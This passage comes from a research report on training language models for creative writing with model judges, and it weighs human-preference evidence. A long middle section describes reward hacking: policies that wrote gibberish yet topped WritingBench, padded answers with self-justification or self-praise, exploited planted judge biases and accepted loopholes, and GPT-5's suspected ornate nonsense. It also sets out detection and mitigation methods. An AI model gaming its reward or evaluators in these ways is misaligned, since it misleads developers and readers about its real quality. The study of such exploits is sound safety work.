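Human preferences in the RcRL study give some support to the other side. Annotators preferred RcRL's stories 70.5% of the time overall, but only 61.5% to 66.5% of the time on each of six specific criteria, including plot, coherence and creativity. The overall preference may be stronger because it combines several slight preferences that usually agree, or because readers were responding to something that none of the six criteria described. Checking whether the choices on the criteria predict the overall choice for each pair of stories would help to separate the two explanations.

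Much may depend on how easily the judge can check each rubric item. When Motwani and colleagues applied their method to medical advice, where an item might ask whether the answer lists a treatment's side effects, scoring each answer alone worked almost as well as comparing answers (improvements of 13.4% and 14.6% over the untrained model). In fiction, scoring each story alone lost most of the gain. An item such as "emotional resonance" names a topic to consider without giving the judge a standard it can apply to one story at a time.

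The most direct test would be to train two policies with the same judge and the same comparisons. For one, the judge would have a rubric, and for the other it would only be asked which story is better. None of the three projects did this. Yang and colleagues came closest with research reports, where separate rubric scores did much better than one overall score, but they tested scores rather than comparisons, and reports are easier to check than stories. RcRL's result with all the criteria at once suggests that most of the benefit in fiction comes from comparison, so a version without criteria might do nearly as well. A training run of that size took the RcRL team one to three days.

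## What exploits did the trained models find?

The POLARIS judge let heavy prose through even though its rubric penalized such prose. In other systems, training added new faults as the reward rose. The best-documented case in creative writing is the policy that Jia and colleagues trained with their scalar reward model for comparison with Writing-Zero.

### Gibberish at the top of the table

The policy trained with scalar rewards began writing largely unreadable gibberish early in training, yet it scored 8.87 on WritingBench, the highest of the nine models that Jia and colleagues tested. On the team's own evaluator it scored 2.83, lower than every model except the untrained one.

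The policy's reward came from Alibaba's in-house scalar model, not from WritingBench. Yet the text that raised this reward also scored well with WritingBench's judge, a language model fine-tuned to grade texts against criteria written for each request. Both models apparently failed to penalize the same flaws, and the request-specific criteria didn't fix this.

Jia and colleagues say their own evaluator resists such hacking. It did much better than WritingBench, but it still gave the scalar-trained policy more than twice the untrained model's score of 1.23. The untrained model's answers may have been worse, since it had never learned to respond to a request. If they weren't, the gibberish raised this evaluator's scores a little too. The evaluator is itself a scalar model, so not all scalar models have this flaw.

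Much of the evidence for ACPO, Writing-RL, Writer-R1 and WRL also comes from WritingBench. Because WritingBench gave its top score to a policy that writes gibberish, higher scores on it aren't enough to show that prose has improved. The gains for Writing-RL and Writer-R1 are more credible because people also rated those models' texts.

Writing-Zero used a different judge and a different algorithm, and either may have helped it avoid this collapse. The starting model may matter too, since Jia and colleagues describe the collapse only for the policy that began as a pretrained model, not for the fine-tuned model they trained with the same scalar reward.

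### Texts that justify themselves

The team also measured two milder exploits, excessive length and self-justification, meaning text that explains how well the response meets the request. The paper doesn't give a unit for length. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Model | Mean length | Self-justification | Share of the text | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then scalar reward and GRPO | 1,872 | 417 | 22% | 1,455 |
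| Pretrained, then critique-writing judge and BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 1,292 | 58 | 4% | 1,234 |
| Fine-tuned, no reinforcement learning | 1,251 | 125 | 10% | 1,126 |

The scalar-trained policy's responses are 580 units longer than Writing-Zero's, and self-justification accounts for 359 of those units. The fine-tuned model has the same habit without any reinforcement learning, presumably because its example answers contained it. The table leaves out the pretrained model that both policies started from, so it does not show whether Writing-Zero unlearned the habit or never had much of it.

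More than a fifth of the scalar-trained policy's text was recognizable as self-justification, which is also odd because its output was largely unreadable. Either many responses stayed readable, or the team measured length at a different point in training.

These figures are good evidence that Writing-Zero resisted both exploits better than one baseline on one laboratory's internal test set. They don't show that judges that write critiques resist these exploits in general. Moonshot, which uses a critic to judge K2's writing, still needed to add a rubric against self-justification.

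### Longer or shorter

Length bias usually makes responses longer. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured this with scalar reward models on a task with reference summaries. Reinforcement learning increased an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average response from 142 to 341 tokens, but the responses' overlap with the reference summaries rose only from 22.8 to 24.1.

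In UniCreative, Wei and colleagues saw long narratives get shorter under reinforcement learning and short forms such as greetings get longer. They give no figures for these changes when they introduce the capped length penalties that ACPO uses to counter them, so the size of the problem is unclear.

Long stories might shrink because of how the judge was trained. Most of its preference pairs came from LitBench, whose designers had removed length as a clue to the winner, so it probably learned little preference for longer stories. It also trained on inputs of at most 5,200 tokens, while two drafts near the policy's 4,000-token limit could together approach 8,000, so it may have been least reliable on the longest drafts. Longer stories also have more room for contradictions, which is why the POLARIS team scaled down the reward for short drafts.

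Beigi and colleagues' remedy is more general than a length penalty. They first train a policy, the Hacker, to get high scores from a frozen reward model by any means. A small classifier, the Auditor, learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from responses that people preferred, using the reward model's internal activations. The Hacker also earns reward for evading the Auditor, so both improve. The Auditor then stays fixed while the real policy trains, and the reward becomes

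$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where $A$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine and $\gamma$ sets the severity. With $\gamma = 1$, a response that scores 1.2 but has only a 25% chance of being genuine gets 0.3. In the summary experiment, this kept the Llama model's responses to 157 tokens and raised the overlap to 25.0.

The formula only works as intended if scores are positive. Bradley-Terry scores can be negative, and a suspicious response that scores −2 would rise to −0.5, so the scores would need to be shifted above zero first. The Auditor also needs access to the reward model's activations, which developers don't have if they use a judge through a commercial service, as POLARIS did with Gemini.

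### Planting a flaw in the judge

It is hard to prove that a policy exploited a particular bias in an ordinary training run, because nobody knows the judge's biases or the true quality of the text. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a known bias to the reward. One judge scores a response against a rubric, and a second checks for a chosen feature. If the feature is present, the reward rises by 0.5, a large bonus given that a rubric score above 0.5 counts as completing the task.

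They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B with GRPO to follow instructions and answer health questions, neither of which is creative writing. The planted biases favored particular words, a fixed format, blessing phrases or self-praise. In six of the eight combinations of task and bias, the total reward kept climbing while the rubric score levelled off or fell. The exceptions were blessings in instruction following and the fixed format in health answers, perhaps because the model seldom produced those features there.

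In instruction following, the policy began to exploit the bias toward favored words around step 116, toward the format around step 301 and toward self-praise around step 478. Wang and colleagues attribute this order to how often each feature appeared in successful responses during the first 60 steps. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful responses as in failed ones, so the rubric discouraged self-praise while the bonus rewarded it. The favored words occurred about equally often in successful and failed responses.

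If the same holds for fiction, models will first find the exploits that look most like good writing. Good stories often contain sensory detail, so a judge that overrates it could begin to distort the prose early in training, and a developer would have trouble telling the distortion from improvement.

The finished models also took WritingBench. Gaps in the table mark the two combinations in which no hacking appeared.

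| Training | WritingBench after instruction following | WritingBench after health questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| No planted bias | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Favored words | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Self-praise | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Fixed format | 4.0 | – |
| Blessing phrases | – | 4.0 |

Here WritingBench scores did reflect the damage, particularly from self-praise, so the benchmark doesn't fail to detect every exploit. Arena-Hard was less reliable. After the instruction-following runs, the policy that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5 on it, while the policy with no planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the exploit happened to suit the language model that judges the benchmark. Kimi K2's creative writing score of 85.0 comes from a later version of Arena-Hard.

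This experiment can't show whether a written critique protects a judge, because the bonus applies regardless of what the first judge concludes. It does show that a small policy can find a flaw quickly. In every exploited run except the one with the fixed format, the share of responses with the favored feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the onset.

### Satisfying the rubric and losing the reader

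Even a judge that applies its rubric perfectly can reward worse writing if the rubric leaves something out, as with the invented sentence about apples in the previous section. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this on medical questions. Strong language models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric. Without a rubric, judges of the same class preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%.

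The judges without a rubric may have been wrong about which answers were better for patients. But careless grading alone can't explain a reversal that large, because a panel of the strongest models available gave the rubric verdicts. The gap could well be wider for stories, where a list of criteria leaves out more. Nobody has published the same test for fiction, although it needs only two sets of verdicts on the same pairs of stories.

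*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect exploits during training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family both grade the policy's responses to unfamiliar prompts. If the training judge's scores rise above the stronger judge's, or it counts criteria as met that the stronger judge does not, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge.

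The remedy is to drop some of the criteria at random at each step, so that the policy doesn't train against a fixed rubric. This should work best against a trick that satisfies a single criterion. The sentence about apples gained 5 points for prompt alignment and 3 for atmosphere, and lost 1 for originality. If training dropped two of the five criteria at random, the sentence would still raise the score in nine draws out of ten, and lower it only when both prompt alignment and atmosphere were dropped.

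*RubricArmor* (2026) tries to fix defects in the rubric before training starts. For the story about Elena, it might add an item on whether the ending leaves readers something to infer.

A stronger judge is a safeguard only if it doesn't miss the same flaws as the weaker one. *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025) compared language model judges with human experts on Tang-style poems, which follow strict rules of meter and rhyme. The model judges rated poems by Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen almost equally. The experts gave Qwen 4.53 and the other two about 3.7, and gave Gemma only 1.72 for following the rules of verse. Some of Gemma's Chinese lines contained English words. The judges as a group missed these faults, which the paper attributes to similar gaps in their pretraining data. The study involved no reinforcement learning, but a policy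 trained on those judges' scores would have gotten little reward for learning the meter.

### Which flaw will a policy find first?

Most judges have several weaknesses, and a policy may exploit only one of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which one before training. They used mathematics problems and judges that decide whether an answer matches a reference. Such judges sometimes accept a lone opening brace, or just the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer.

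They define a flaw's exposure as the number of rewarded responses that it would produce per training step at the start:

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot p \cdot f$$

$N$ is the number of responses per step (256 in their runs), $p$ is how often the policy produces the pattern, and $f$ is how often the judge accepts it. A made-up example about stories shows why both $p$ and $f$ matter.

| Habit | Share of drafts | Judge rewards it | Exposure |
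|---|---|---|---|
| A closing note that praises the story | 2% | 80% | 4.1 |
| Unreadable fragments | 0.01% | 95% | 0.02 |

The judge is weaker against fragments, but the policy would receive only about seven rewards for them in 300 steps, too few to learn to produce them regularly. It would receive four rewards per step for the note.

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy in 36 main runs with seven judges. In 12 runs, the policy exploited a flaw in the judge, and each time the first exploit was the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of those 12 runs. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 became established in the main runs.

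These patterns appeared in only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses. The researchers therefore planted them in a short round of fine-tuning, and the runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Exploits may emerge more easily in creative writing. Jia and colleagues' fine-tuned model already spent a tenth of its text on self-justification. A pretrained model also produces more kinds of odd text than a fine-tuned one, which may partly explain why only the pretrained policy collapsed under the scalar reward.

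Two of the judges that the policy exploited derive from DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length. One was specially trained to verify answers and had a static accuracy of 0.979, against 0.933 for the other. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one, because the more accurate judge was much more likely to accept a lone brace. The runs can't show whether critiques help, because the judges don't write literary critiques.

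Lyu and colleagues also tried banning one pattern by rule in four runs, and each time the policy found a different one. They correctly predicted the replacement in three of the four. K2's published rubrics similarly forbid two specific tricks. Such rules are useful, but the developer then has to look for whatever the policy tries next. In three later runs, a second exploit replaced the first without any ban. Once the first made up most of each group, a pattern that the judge accepted even more often could still become more common.

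All of the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems because of GRPO's normalization, which gives a rewarded response a larger advantage when fewer others in its group are rewarded. In a group of eight, a rewarded response gets an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one, but 0.54 if six are rewarded. On a hard problem, the exploit is often the only response that earns any reward.

BRPO may be safer than GRPO for this reason, although Jia and colleagues didn't test it. A draft that beats its reference gets +1 however many others also win, so a lone trick never earns a larger advantage than an ordinary win. The risk is greater when drafts compete with texts they rarely beat and the algorithm normalizes the rewards. If a trick made one draft in eight win, that draft would get the full advantage of 2.47.

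### Do judges make stories more alike?

A policy can also raise its reward by writing the same kind of story repeatedly. Writing judges rarely penalize this because they evaluate only one or two texts at a time. If every heroine is called Elena and every house is silent, each story may still deserve a good score, and only a reader of many stories would notice the repetition.

In the clearest measurement, by Damani and colleagues, the policy produced its narrowest range of stories when it trained on the judge's verdicts alone. Training by imitation alone had produced almost no overwritten stories, so the judge probably caused the overwriting.

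Some of the sameness in models' writing arises before any judge is involved. Wei and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict likely text tends towards safe, probable words, which makes its writing fluent and bland. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) similarly argue in *LLMs Generate Kitsch* that language models produce kitsch because of how they are trained. They also found that readers perceive machine-written stories as kitschier than human ones, once the analysis accounts for what each reader means by "kitsch".

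In the forum post *AI Can't Write Good Fiction*, a writer who used to run a flash fiction review complains that OpenAI and DeepSeek models make the same obvious choices in their stories, from concept to phrasing. This is one reader's opinion, but if two companies' models share the habit, it probably has a common cause, such as similar pretraining text or similar judges.

Damani and colleagues' comparison avoids this ambiguity because the methods shared a starting point. A fuller version would give the same few hundred prompts to a model before and after training on a judge, and count repeated names, plots and phrases across the stories. Names would be particularly useful because a character's name should have little effect on the judge's score. If one name became more common anyway, it would probably be because it tends to appear alongside something that the judge does reward.

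### GPT-5 and literary nonsense

The best-known suspected exploit in a released model is in OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, argued that month that GPT-5's fiction often sounds literary without making sense. He attributes this to OpenAI optimizing the model to write text that other language models rate highly, whether or not people find it coherent. OpenAI has not published how it trained GPT-5 to write fiction, so outsiders cannot check this explanation.

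Heilig then tested the other half of his idea, that GPT models overrate such prose. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), an AFP report published in The Star, describes the test. Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He altered them repeatedly, adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate each version's literary quality out of 10. One near-nonsense version, which began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash", received a high rating.

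The effect appeared in models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the newest at the time, and persisted when they reasoned before scoring. Adding nonsense to an argument also raised the models' ratings of it in some cases and lowered them in others. Heilig's study has not yet been peer reviewed.

He also noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspects that someone at OpenAI modified the model to recognize them. If so, the change was narrow, because the newer models still rated other nonsense highly. Similarly, when a rule closed one loophole in Lyu and colleagues' runs, the policies found another.

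Henry Shevlin, of the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, agreed that this kind of flaw leaves automated processes with little human oversight open to exploitation. He doubted that people are very different, though, since almost every form of reasoning has blind spots. If human readers also fall for grand, empty prose, a policy trained with a reward model based on their choices would learn to write it too.

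Heilig's ratings suggest that a GPT model would make a poor judge of ornate nonsense. They don't measure the other factor in exposure, how often a policy in training would write such nonsense, because Heilig composed the test sentences himself. GPT-5's own fiction is evidence that it writes such prose, but the cause could be something other than a judge. A model that had learned from its pretraining text to favor ornate fragments would probably both write them and rate them highly, even if no judge had ever trained it.

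## Do human readers prefer the results?

Readers mostly prefer the results. At least seven groups have asked people to judge texts from a policy trained with one of these rewards. Six compared the policy with the model it started from, and people favored the trained version each time. It is much less certain that the written critiques caused this preference. Only two groups have asked readers to compare texts from a policy trained by a critique-writing judge with texts from one trained by a scalar model, and only one of them got a clear result.

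### Writing-R1 and the sign test

Jia and colleagues had people compare Writing-R1 with other models on 166 requests, which were probably mostly in Chinese, like the rest of their data. The researchers don't identify these readers or say whether they knew which model had written which answer.

A sign test is a simple way to check such results for luck. It leaves out the ties and treats every other comparison as a coin flip, which is what it would be if the two models were equally good. Against its starting model, Writing-R1 won 47 comparisons and lost 13, so the probability of a split at least that lopsided in either direction is

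$$p = 2\sum_{k=47}^{60}\binom{60}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{60} \approx 0.00001$$

Against the model trained with the scalar reward, it won 28 comparisons and lost 18, and the same calculation gives about 0.18. Chance could easily explain this result, but clearly not the first one.

The test was too small for a p-value of 0.18 to show that the two training methods are equally good. If Writing-R1 really wins 61% of the comparisons in which readers see a difference, as it did here, a test would need about 590 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Jia and colleagues used fewer than a third that many.

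Reinforcement learning noticeably changed the quality of the answer on only about one request in three. Readers saw no difference between Writing-R1 and its starting model on 64% of the requests, and none between Writing-R1 and the scalar-trained model on 72%.

Jia and colleagues print three requests with answers from both fine-tuned policies. One user wants the text for a farewell card to a cat of 15 years. The scalar-trained policy wrote four cards in different styles, then explained its design in a list of points. Writing-R1 wrote one longer card in verse and explained its design in five points. It also explained its photo caption for a fan of *Roman Holiday*. Only its third answer, a message that comforts a friend after a breakup by talking about soup, chocolate and hot pot, came without commentary. The team measured the low rate of self-justification on Writing-Zero, and Writing-R1 evidently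 still justifies some of its answers.

These examples also suggest that readers were choosing partly between formats, such as one card or four, and some people would like several to choose from. A reader who had seen a few answers from each policy could probably have told the policies apart, even with the names hidden. None of the three requests is for a story.

Writing-Zero, the policy that learned to write without example answers, has no reported test with human readers. The claim that a pretrained model can catch up with fine-tuned ones without them therefore depends on the team's own reward model.

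### RLCS on story continuations

Li and colleagues did test stories. Annotators compared continuations by their policy, RLCS, with those of other models on 300 prompts not used in its training. The paper doesn't describe the annotators or mention blinding. They may have been the screenwriters who labelled the judge's data, in which case the policy was trained towards the taste of the people who evaluated it. The team's judging prompt is in Chinese, so the stories probably are too.

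| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses | Share won, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing-R1 against its starting model | 28.3% | 63.9% | 7.8% | 78% |
| Writing-R1 against scalar-reward training | 16.9% | 72.3% | 10.8% | 61% |
| RLCS against its starting model | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% | 81% |
| RLCS against scalar-reward training | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% | 76% |
| RLCS against Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% | 70% |

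The win rates in the first column aren't comparable between the two systems because Writing-R1's readers declared far more ties. With ties excluded, the two policies beat their starting models by about the same margin.

The RLCS percentages don't fit 300 single judgments, since 72.4% of 300 is 217.2. Presumably several people judged each prompt. Their verdicts on the same pair of stories wouldn't be independent, so a cautious test counts each prompt once. Even then, RLCS has about 177 wins and 76 losses against Gemini, its strongest opponent, and a sign test gives p far below 0.001. That test only accounts for chance in the choice of prompts and readers, and neither group reports training its policy a second time to see how much the result varies.

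The win over Gemini is impressive, but RLCS also benefited from a lot of training that didn't involve the judge. The team started with a 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen and pretrained it further on about 30 billion tokens of story text. They then trained it to imitate about 5,000 passages from published novels, each up to 2,000 characters long. Gemini and other models had inferred a background, an outline and character profiles from each passage, so the policy had already been trained on the exact format of the test.

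In the table, the odds of RLCS beating its starting model are 72.4 to 17.5, or 4.1, and the odds of it beating Gemini are 2.3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, Gemini would then beat the starting model roughly 64% of the time. So preparing the model with story text and novels wasn't enough on its own to beat Gemini, and reinforcement learning seems to have put it ahead. Without that preparation, a model trained with reinforcement learning might still have lost to Gemini.

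### Was it the critique?

The table's comparison with scalar-reward training changes both the reward model and the entropy weights. Li and colleagues also changed each one separately.

| What the other policy lacked | RLCS win rate |
|---|---|
| The critique-writing judge (a scalar model replaced it) | 62.7% |
| The entropy weights (uniform weights replaced them) | 58.9% |
| Both | 66.8%, with 12.3% ties |

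The paper doesn't give ties for the first two rows. Even if RLCS lost every comparison it didn't win, p would be well below 0.001 for the judge and about 0.002 for the weights. The rows are also reasonably consistent with each other. If the two changes worked independently, the Bradley-Terry formula would predict a 71% win rate for both together, and the measured rate is 73% with ties counted as half a win.

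The 62.7% result is the best evidence from human readers that training with a critique-writing judge leads to better stories. Li and colleagues conclude from it that the judge's "rich, multi-dimensional feedback and explicit reasoning" are critical. But the policy never receives that reasoning, only a reward of +1 or −1. The judge also agreed with screenwriters 14 points more often than the scalar model did, and this alone might explain the better stories. Separating the effect of the critiques from that of accuracy would have required a scalar model as accurate as the judge.

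Jia and colleagues come close to that test because their scalar model was more accurate than their critique-writing judge, although they also changed the algorithm. Their readers rarely noticed a difference, and Writing-R1's lead was small enough to be due to chance. Together, the two studies suggest that a critique-writing judge beats a poor scalar model, but nobody knows yet whether it beats a good one.

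### Gains without a written critique

*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, preprint, August 2025), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, keeps the scalar reward model and adds a second check. The reward model scores literary quality and was trained on 200,000 human-labelled pairs. A separate language model, Qwen2.5-72B, turns each request into a checklist of constraints, such as a word limit or a required phrase, and decides whether the draft meets all of them, without judging the prose.

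The two signals are hard to add together because one is a score and the other is only a pass or a fail. RLMR instead subtracts a penalty from every draft that fails, and makes it just large enough that all of them end up below the group's average. With $n$ drafts, of which $k$ fail, the penalty is at least

$$\delta = \frac{n \cdot r_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the failing drafts and $\gamma$ is how far below the average they must land. In the version published at the AAAI conference, Liao and colleagues generally set $\gamma$ to 0.5.

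The four openings in the first section scored 9, 7, 7 and 1. If the best one exceeded a word limit, its penalty would be (36 + 2 − 24)/3, or 4.67, which would cut its score to 4.33. The group's average would drop to 4.83, giving the best opening an advantage of −0.20 and openings 2 and 3 an advantage of +0.88 each. The same rule would lower the score of draft D in the rubric example, the one with the light switch, for leaving out the garden.

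Human annotators judged answers to 200 requests from WriteEval, the team's own collection of Chinese writing tasks. The paper describes a blind procedure for choosing WriteEval's reference answers but doesn't mention one for this evaluation. RLMR won 45.5% of comparisons with a policy trained on the scalar reward alone, and 33.5% with one trained on a simple average of the two signals.

RLMR's win rate of 33.5% could be a clear lead if most of the other results were ties. On 200 requests, that would be 67 wins, and a sign test would give p below 0.05 only if RLMR had lost 45 or fewer. The text reports the wins, but the ties and losses are shown only in a chart.

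The abstract instead gives a win rate of 72.75% in "manual expert pairwise evaluations", a figure the paper never explains. That would be 145.5 wins out of 200 comparisons, so presumably either ties count as half a win or the figure pools several comparisons.

The annotators' guidelines also define overall performance by how much editing an answer needs, which isn't literary judgment in the usual sense. An answer scores 3 out of 5 if it needs changes to no more than 30% of its text, and 4 if it needs changes to no more than 10%.

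One of the printed tasks is to write a doctor's reply to a patient's thank-you letter, opening and closing the reply with two exact sentences. The policy trained on writing quality alone left out the opening sentence and got 3 points. The policy trained on the simple average included both sentences but wrote a formulaic letter and got 2. These scores fit poorly with the stated reason for the pass-or-fail check, that meeting only some of the constraints is as bad as meeting none.

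Readers preferred RLMR to the policy trained on the scalar reward alone, even though no model had written a critique of the prose. They didn't compare it with the untrained model, so their preference is evidence about the constraint check, not about reinforcement learning as a whole. Part of what readers value is that the answer does what they asked, which a checklist can enforce.

### The other human tests, and gains that only models have confirmed

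The remaining four groups developed Writing-RL, RcRL, POLARIS and Writer-R1. The judges in the RcRL, POLARIS and Writer-R1 tests didn't know which model had written each text, so these tests are better protected against favoritism than those of Writing-R1, RLCS and RLMR. But they are small, with two to four judges each, and they don't show which part of the training helped because they compared whole systems with untrained models or with a larger model.

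For the parts, the evidence comes almost entirely from models:

- Competing with references that get harder (Writing-RL) has support from benchmark scores only.
- The same is true of introducing criteria one at a time, and of comparing stories instead of scoring them alone (both RcRL).
- GPT-5.4 alone assessed the benefit of putting a human story in each group (POLARIS).
- VARL's closeness to human stories is a finding by GPT-5.5.
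- UniCreative's and WRL's gains come from benchmarks, including WritingBench, which gave its top score to gibberish.

Kimi K2's 85% for creative writing also came from a language model judge, and its human votes on the LMSYS Arena covered all kinds of questions, not just creative writing.

How much a model's verdict is worth depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. The best untrained judge that Fein and colleagues tested agreed with readers on 73% of story pairs. If the other 27% were random mistakes, a policy that readers prefer 70.5% of the time would win only

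$$0.705 \times 0.73 + 0.295 \times 0.27 \approx 0.59$$

of the judge's comparisons. Random mistakes make a real improvement look smaller. RcRL is a useful check because people preferred its stories 70.5% of the time, while GPT-5.2 gave it 73.9% and 69.3% on two benchmarks. So GPT-5.2 wasn't a judge with 27% random error. Either it agreed with readers more often on these stories, or it had a taste of its own that the policy happened to satisfy and that made up the difference. For RcRL the distinction hardly matters, because people liked the stories anyway. For a policy that no reader has judged, there is no way to tell a real gain from a shared taste between two models.

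### Has anyone replicated these results?

No independent team seems to have published a replication of Writing-Zero or RLCS, though at least one company has offered to pay for one. Prime Intellect, which runs a public hub of training environments for reinforcement learning, offered a $1,200 bounty for a full implementation of the method by Jia and colleagues. It rated the task "Very Hard" and promised enough computing power for the training experiments if the work progressed. A complete solution had to generate preference pairs from public sources or existing models, train the judge, and then train the writer with it.

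The task appeared around August 2025, and Algora's *Bounties* page still listed it in February 2026. In early May 2026 the task's own page showed no completed claim, only a message from someone asking whether it was still open. This is weak evidence about whether the method works, because the fee is small for months of difficult work and a team could have tried and failed without posting anything.

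Outsiders can't replicate the study exactly. Jia and colleagues printed the judge's whole prompt, but Alibaba hasn't released Qwen3-32B-Base, the model they started from. Their 200,000 preference pairs, their training requests and the fine-tuned model behind Writing-R1 are all in-house. An outside team could use a smaller public model and LitBench's public pairs instead, but if the replication failed, the cause might be these substitutes rather than the method.

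RLCS is the nearest thing to a confirmation. Li and colleagues used Writing-Zero's random reference with a different judge, different data and a much larger policy, and human readers liked the result. But both teams work at Alibaba, and Li and colleagues didn't test the random reference against any alternative.

### Against professional writers

None of the seven groups reports asking people to compare a trained policy's text with a professional's. The only two comparisons with human authors used models as judges, and the policies lost both. On the training rubric, GPT-5.4 gave the published stories in the POLARIS study 68.7 and POLARIS's stories 52.1. In 22% of comparisons, GPT-5.5 preferred VARL's stories to those of Reddit users, most of whom are presumably amateurs.

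The real gap could be wider than in these scores if the judges share the bias towards machine-written prose described earlier. For POLARIS, it could also be narrower, because the prompts came from the published stories.

WriteEval doesn't show whether human readers prefer the results, because although human experts picked its reference answers, six language models wrote the candidates. Claude Opus 4 judged that RLMR's 32-billion-parameter policy beat the experts' pick from those candidates 11.6% of the time, up from 3.9% before training.

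Li and colleagues already have most of what they need to test reader preference properly, because each of their training examples pairs an outline with the passage a novelist wrote. They could set aside some novels, have RLCS write from the same outlines, and ask readers to choose between the two passages without telling them who wrote which. Readers should judge the prose without seeing the outline, because it comes from the novelist's passage, which would have an advantage in following it. The novels would also have to be recent, because the 30 billion tokens of story text might contain older ones, and a policy that had memorized a passage would seem to write better than it does.

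The choice of readers would also matter. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their judge reflects the preferences of the people who labelled its data. If screenwriters preferred the novelist's writing and casual readers preferred the policy's, averaging the two groups would hide that difference.
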